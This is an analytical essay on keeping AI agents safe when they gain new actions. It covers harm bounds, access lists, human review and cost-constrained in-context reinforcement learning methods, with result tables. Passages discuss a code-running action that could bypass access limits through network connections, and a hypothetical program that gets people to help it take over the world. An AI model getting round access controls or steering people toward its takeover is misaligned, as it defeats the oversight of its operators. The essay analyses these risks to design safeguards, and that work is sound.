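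The bound suits a recommender better than a robot. A new tutorial that closely resembles an old one may only slightly change the probabilities of what the user does next. But if the grid robot gets a diagonal step, that step always lands in a different cell from every old move, so the next-state probabilities differ by 2, the largest possible amount. With ρε = 2 and γ = 0.9, even the halved bound is 90, though total harm can't exceed 10. The diagonal step actually adds little, since going north and then east leads to the same cell. The bound can't reflect this because its proof replaces one action with only one other action.

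The arm that opens doors makes new harm possible. Suppose harm is 1 in a room behind a closed door and 0 everywhere else. Without the arm, even the worst policy causes no harm. With the arm, a robot that is in the room from time step 3 onwards causes a total discounted harm of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. None of the old actions comes close to opening a door, so the bound isn't useful for the arm. It fails for new kinds of actuator in general, and those are the cases where an engineer would need it most.

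The evidence that agents can transfer their skills is also weakest for new kinds of action, so the competence limit and the bound partly compensate for each other. An agent may very soon use a new action skilfully if the action is a lot like the old ones, but such an action should add little to the worst harm the agent could do. A new kind of action could add a lot of harm, but the agent will probably use it badly at first.

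The leaking skill shows how both can fail together. A policy trained on the safe version can use the leaking one immediately. If the state includes only the robot's position, the two versions have identical next-state probabilities, so the bound implies that the leaking one adds no harm. The bound covers only harms that are recorded in the state, so someone would have to think to include the fuel on the floor.

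To use the bound in practice, an operator would also have to know ρ and the distances between actions, but LAICA's agent sees only labels, and Chandak and colleagues assume smoothness without measuring it. Even with those values, the bound would describe only what the actions allow, without predicting what the agent will do. For example, a robot that could always block a fire exit but never did might start doing so after a new action changes its policy.

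### Keeping control of the wiring

Defenders of fixed action sets can accept all of this and still say that people decide what to connect. The robot's ability to learn to use the arm doesn't matter if nobody attaches it. Karnofsky similarly thought the way to deal with reckless programmers was through security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

A system can also leave this decision to people. Chandak and colleagues describe earlier work by Mandel and others in which people supply new actions, and the system requests them only in the states where a new action is most likely to improve performance. People also learn from each request where the system would use the action, which should help them review it.

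Branwen's objection is economic. People use Google Maps because they want to arrive somewhere, so a car that drives itself there is worth more to them than good directions. Human checks also take up a larger share of the total time as machines get faster. A one-minute check accounts for 9 percent of the total if the calculation takes ten minutes, and 98 percent if it takes one second. Branwen gives the example of a trading program in which human oversight causes half of the delay, so improving everything else can at most double the program's speed.

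He also describes how people's role shrank in "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

A system administrator in the discussion under Karnofsky's post described the same progression in everyday work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it is reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He said he had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises. This is one person's account, but it describes an ordinary way for a tool to become an agent without any single large decision.

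Branwen also argues that a program learns better if it can act, because it can then choose which data to collect. Headless-AD depends completely on this ability. If it were not allowed to take an action, it could not learn what that action does unless a person ran the trials for it.

The best reply to the argument about delays is that a fixed action set removes most of the checking. A person has to approve every decision a tool makes, but has to approve each of a robot's actions only once. After that, the robot can run at full speed.

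This reply is weaker when actions change often. An afternoon of human review adds little delay if an agent needs lengthy retraining to use a new tool, but it may account for most of the delay if the agent can use the tool immediately. A shop whose products change every day would face that delay every day, and its managers would have a reason to shorten the review or let another program do it. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to more autonomous systems. The strength of the access limit will therefore depend on whether organisations are willing to accept delays.

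### How soon skill follows access

A more pessimistic view is that an adaptable agent makes any lapse in access control much more serious. If someone connects the wrong device to a standard policy, the policy will ignore it or use it badly, and people may notice before it does much harm. An adaptable agent may learn to use the device well, as Headless-AD did with actions it had not seen in training.

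That result doesn't show that agents become skilled with new actions immediately. Headless-AD experimented over many episodes, and the robot arm of Yang and colleagues needed an expert's recordings. An operator watching either system would have had some time to intervene.

But the amount of time depends on the agent. On the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, AI systems went from almost complete failure to high scores within a few months. An operator who relies on an agent's lack of skill would have to retest that assumption whenever the agent or its method of adapting improves.

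The people who connect an action may also remove the competence limit unintentionally. Engineers routinely write documentation for a new tool, and that may be enough for some agents to use the tool. The language model in the Show-Harness experiment, for example, could use arbitrarily named controls once it had written explanations of them.

### Four moves, many plans

A fixed action set may also never have offered much protection. Over 100 steps, a robot with four moves has 4¹⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the people who approved the four moves have not examined those plans. As in the lava example, whether the robot survives can depend on the order of its moves, even when every move is approved.

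In a simple world, reviewers can examine places instead of plans. On open ground, all those plans of 100 moves can reach only 20,201 cells from a given start. If harm depends on which cell the robot is in, people can inspect the cells, or fence some of them off, without considering every route. This argument for fixed action sets is good for a robot on a factory floor, but much weaker for a recommender, where the state includes what a person has already seen and how they reacted.

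Counting actions is even less informative if one of them accepts code. Suppose the grid robot gets a fifth action, "run this program", which takes up to 100 characters of text. This adds only one action to the list, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ ways to fill in exactly 100 characters from an ordinary keyboard. Most of them do nothing, but people can't review the rest one by one. Anyone who approves the action is therefore approving everything the computer allows such a program to do.

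An action like this can also get around the access limit. If the program can open a network connection, it may be able to control a door or another robot that nobody deliberately connected to the agent. The methods for unseen actions can't get around the limit by themselves, since they only help an agent use actions already on its list.

The natural response is to restrict the computer that runs the program by blocking its network access and allowing it to use only certain functions. Hou and colleagues' agent worked under a limit of this kind. It could generate any string of bytes, but its environment executed only some of them. People then need to review the list of permitted functions, and its protection depends on whether the restrictions can be bypassed.

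Free text raises the same problem when the reader is a person. Even a tool that only displays its answers can affect the world, because people act on them. Branwen points out that Google Maps exists so that people will follow its directions, and that those directions can change traffic and make driving in an area worse. A commenter under Karnofsky's post described a more extreme case, in which people follow a program's long, complicated plans without understanding them and unknowingly help it take over the world.

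An Oracle AI's only kind of action is to answer, and the effects of its answers depend on what its readers are willing to do. Unlike a computer, a person can refuse to act on an answer. But Branwen expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, so this protection may be weakest with the tools people use most.

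## Keeping safety limits when the actions are new

An agent that learns what its actions do by trying them may discover that an action is harmful only after the action has caused harm. A simple calculation shows how often to expect this.

### The cost of finding out by trial

Suppose a robot has a list of unlabelled actions. Of these, h are harmful, g are useful and the rest do nothing. The robot tries them in random order, without repeats, and stops at the first useful one.

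The actions that do nothing make the search longer but don't affect the harm, so we can ignore them. Each of the other h + g actions is equally likely to come first in the order, and h of them are harmful. The chance that the robot tries a harmful action before a useful one is therefore

h / (h + g)

To find how many harmful actions it tries on average, take any one of them. The robot tries it only if it comes before all g useful actions. Each of these g + 1 actions is equally likely to come first, so the chance is 1/(g + 1). Adding this up over all h harmful actions gives

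h / (g + 1)

With five harmful actions and one useful one, the chance of harm is 5/6, and the robot tries 2.5 harmful actions on average. The chance matters more if a single mistake could destroy the robot, and the average matters more if the damage adds up, like scratches.

Real agents can do worse, because they don't always stop at the first success. Headless-AD tried an average of 57 actions out of about 70 in its grid task. If five of the 70 had been harmful and it had been as likely to try them as the others, it would have tried about four of them.

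An accurate description reduces the harm. If it identifies four of the five harmful actions and the robot skips them, h falls to 1, the chance of harm falls to 50 percent, and the expected number of harmful actions tried falls to 0.5. A false description can be worse than none. If it labels a harmful action as the useful one, the robot tries that action first, so harm is certain and the expected number rises to 3. If it labels the useful action as harmful, the robot skips it and tries all five harmful ones.

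The risk is greater with actions very different from the training ones, because Headless-AD may take a while to understand them, as Sinii and colleagues warn. Malicious additions to the list also raise the risk, and Headless-AD can't recognise them in advance because their random vectors look like any others. In the example, one malicious addition raises the chance of harm from 5/6 to 6/7 and the expected number of harmful trials from 2.5 to 3.

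### Training an agent to stay within a budget

If harm adds up over an episode, designers can set a budget for it. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximize its reward while keeping its total cost per episode within the budget. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained an in-context agent for this setting with SCARED, their method from 2025. The network receives its past rewards and costs and, at every step, its remaining budget.

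Training maximises

E[Σₖ Gₖ] − λ Σₖ max(0, E[Cₖ] − δ)

where Gₖ and Cₖ are the total reward and cost of episode k, δ is the budget and λ is the weight of the penalty. The weight rises while the costliest episode is over budget and falls when all episodes are under it. Suppose the budget is 5 and the expected costs of two episodes are 8 and 2. The penalty is 3λ, all of it from the first episode, so the agent has no reason to become even more cautious in the second.

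Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if this procedure converges to a policy, that policy earns the most reward possible while keeping each episode's expected cost within the budget. They don't prove that training will converge. A policy that meets the budget on average can still exceed it in individual episodes.

SCARED was tested on five tasks. One is a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, where stepping on an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. In two others, simulated robots called Point and Car look for a goal among hidden obstacles in continuous space. The last two use simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which incur costs when they exceed a speed limit. In the first three tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. In the last two, the speed limits used in testing were new but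 came from the same range as in training.

In all five tasks, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes while its weights stayed frozen. It also got more reward when it had a larger cost budget. Two other methods, which update their weights for each new task, did not achieve this combination.

SCARED still has to hit an obstacle to learn where the obstacle is. It also depends on a cost signal that covers the relevant harm. If a robot's sensor counts only collisions, the cost signal won't include a fuel leak. Moeini and colleagues say their method does not eliminate risk, especially from hazards that the model leaves out, and that people should combine it with human oversight and other safety measures.

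### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's network takes the remaining budget as an input, but it can still choose an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a check on each action, called a shield. It changes the policy's probabilities to

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−max(0, Q(a) − B))

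Here B is the remaining budget and Q(a) is the predicted cost of the rest of the episode if the agent takes action a. Four networks each predict this cost, and the shield uses the highest prediction.

Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The remaining budget is 2, and the predicted costs are 5, 2 and 1. Only the first action is over budget, by 3, so the shield multiplies its probability by e⁻³, or about 0.05. After rescaling, the probabilities are 7, 70 and 23 percent. So the agent will still sometimes take an action whose predicted cost is over budget. For robots with continuous controls, the shield samples eight commands from the policy and chooses among them.

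The table compares SCARED with and without the shield on the same five tasks. Costs are averages per episode.

| Task | Reward, SCARED | Reward, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Point, from episode 3 | not reported | not reported | 4.00 | 2.99 |
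| Car, from episode 2 | not reported | not reported | 2.95 | 2.37 |

The shield improved both reward and cost in the grid and in Ant. In HalfCheetah, it cut cost by 81 percent but also cut reward by 39 percent. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was too cautious in HalfCheetah because its model of the environment was least accurate there.

The figures for Point and Car leave out the first episodes, when the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED. Over all episodes and a range of budgets, the shielded agent's costs were only 2 percent lower than SCARED's in Point and 1 percent lower in Car. The early episodes matter most for unseen actions, because the agent has the least information then about what the actions do.

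The shield also exceeded some budgets close to zero, where even a small error breaks the limit. It is therefore better suited to limiting scratches than to preventing a single fatal mistake. In the experiments, the shield allowed some slack by treating the remaining budget as 25 or 50 percent larger than it was.

Kwon and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. If an action's predicted cost is below the remaining budget by some margin, then at least one action available at the next step has nearly the same margin. The margin shrinks by at most the sum of two errors, one in the cost prediction and one in the model of the environment, so the guarantee weakens as those errors grow. In a related check, the predicted cost was high enough in about 90 percent of steps in three tasks, but in only about 70 percent in the grid and HalfCheetah.

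They also tried a stricter shield that rules out every action over budget. If all actions are over budget, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. This shield performed about the same in most tasks, but in HalfCheetah it raised both reward and cost. When predictions are poor, a small error can put an action on the wrong side of a strict limit.

### Becoming more cautious after an expensive episode

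Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on other agents' learning histories, can also include costs. Moeini and colleagues tested a version with costs, Safe AD, but it worked poorly on several tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) changed Safe AD's training data and added a way to adjust its caution during use.

The new data come from a hand-designed teacher, which starts by searching for the goal or the speed limit and explores more when it has more budget left. In the navigation tasks, once it finds the goal, it uses what it has learned to get there. But it treats ground as free of hazards until it incurs a cost there, so the transformer learns from a teacher that finds hazards by running into them.

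In the grid, varying the teacher's budget when generating training data, instead of always using the largest one, raised Safe AD's final reward by 0.167 and lowered its cost by about 0.8 per episode. In the other tasks, its final reward also rose, but its cost sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

The adjustment, called A-Lag, uses an additional output layer that predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action. It changes the policy to

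π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ ĉ(a))

The weight λ starts at zero and changes after each episode in proportion to the episode's cost minus the budget, within fixed limits. In the grid, the change is this difference divided by 15. With a budget of 5, λ rises by 0.2 after an episode that costs 8 and returns to zero if the next episode costs 2. A-Lag therefore has no effect in the first episode and makes the agent more cautious only after it has gone over budget.

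Kwon and colleagues tested this on their own versions of the five tasks, so their figures can't be compared with those in the previous table. Each cell gives the result for Safe AD, then for A-Lag. Reward is the average over the last three episodes, and excess is the average amount over budget, counting episodes within budget as zero.

| Task | Reward | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Excess |
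|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 23% / 18% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| Point | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 14% / 14% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| Car | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 21% / 16% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12% / 16% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 36% / 18% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five tasks, but it earned less reward in four of them. In HalfCheetah, where it earned more, it also went over budget more often. In Ant, it went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by about twice as much each time, so the overall excess was almost the same. Average cost alone does not show how often or how far episodes go over budget, and the earlier two papers did not report how often individual episodes did so.

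The adjustment doesn't explain all of these differences. In Ant, the same network with λ held at zero had a cost of 3.54, and the adjustment raised it to 4.08. In the other four tasks, the adjustment lowered the cost. A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depended on the training data. A-Lag had the lower cost in 16 of 25 combinations of task and teacher quality.

### New surroundings, but the same actions

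None of these three studies changed the action set. Their tests moved goals and obstacles or changed speed limits, but a step north still moved the agent north. The agents had to learn where or when familiar actions caused harm, so the results don't show whether they would stay within their safety limits while learning what a new action does.

Some of the designs would also need changes to accept a new action. In the grid, A-Lag's cost layer has one output per action, so a fifth move would have no predicted cost, just as it would have no score in a standard policy. The shield was also designed to assess only actions that the policy can already choose.

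A cost predictor could instead take an action embedding as input, as Jain and colleagues' policy does. It would then estimate the cost of any action that someone has described or recorded. The estimate might be good for a tool that closely resembles the training tools, but it would be a guess for a new kind of tool. With Headless-AD's random vectors, the predictor would have no information specific to a new action until the agent had tried it.

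### Permitted actions and predicted costs

A list of permitted actions does the opposite, blocking each new action until a person approves it. An action that nobody has assessed is therefore delayed rather than tried. If a shop adds 60 products a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take ten hours of staff time a day. A cost predictor that accepts embeddings could assess all 60 almost immediately.

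But the predictor may be wrong about the actions least like its training data. In the earlier example, the shield reduced an action's probability from 60 to 7 percent because its predicted cost was 5 and the remaining budget was 2. If that action were new and the networks wrongly predicted a cost of 1, the shield would leave its probability at 60 percent. With a list, the probability would be zero until someone had reviewed the action.

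Using the highest of four predictions helps only when the networks disagree. All four learn from the same experience, so they may all underestimate the cost of the same unfamiliar action. Even with familiar actions, the benefit was uneven. In Point and HalfCheetah, the predicted cost was high enough slightly less often with the highest prediction than with the average.

A predictor can also wrongly discourage a useful action, as the shield may have done in HalfCheetah. Reviewers can make the same mistake, and they can approve a harmful action if its description is wrong. However, a reviewer can withhold approval because the description is incomplete. The shield always produces a number, without showing how much relevant experience it is based on.

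The predictor's main advantage is that it takes the situation into account, whereas a list that permits "north" permits it even next to lava. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of how much this matters. In its experiment, a simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed, but the car's available actions did not. Without safety rules, the car committed an average of 165 violations. Fixed rules reduced this to 4.8, and rules that adapted to current and predicted traffic reduced it to 1.6, with 8 percent less reward than the fixed rules.

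Fixed rules therefore prevented most of the violations, and adapting them prevented about two-thirds of the rest. The fixed rules limited how the car drove, so they were more flexible than a plain list of permitted actions. The adaptive rules used traffic conditions taken directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would lack. Tomashevskiy notes that they could be wrong when conditions change in ways the predictor doesn't cover.

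An operator can use both safeguards: a list of the actions the agent may ever take, and a predictor that discourages permitted actions when they look too harmful. The operator could first let the agent try a new action in a simulator or under supervision, which would improve the predictor where it has little data. However, a simulator reveals only the harms that someone has built into it.

It would be safer for people to review every new action whose embedding is far from those of the training actions, whatever its predicted cost. Reviewing only the new actions with a high predicted cost would save time, but it would let through an unfamiliar action whose cost the predictor underestimates. Even the safer rule could miss a harmful action if the recordings used to make its embedding left out the harm.
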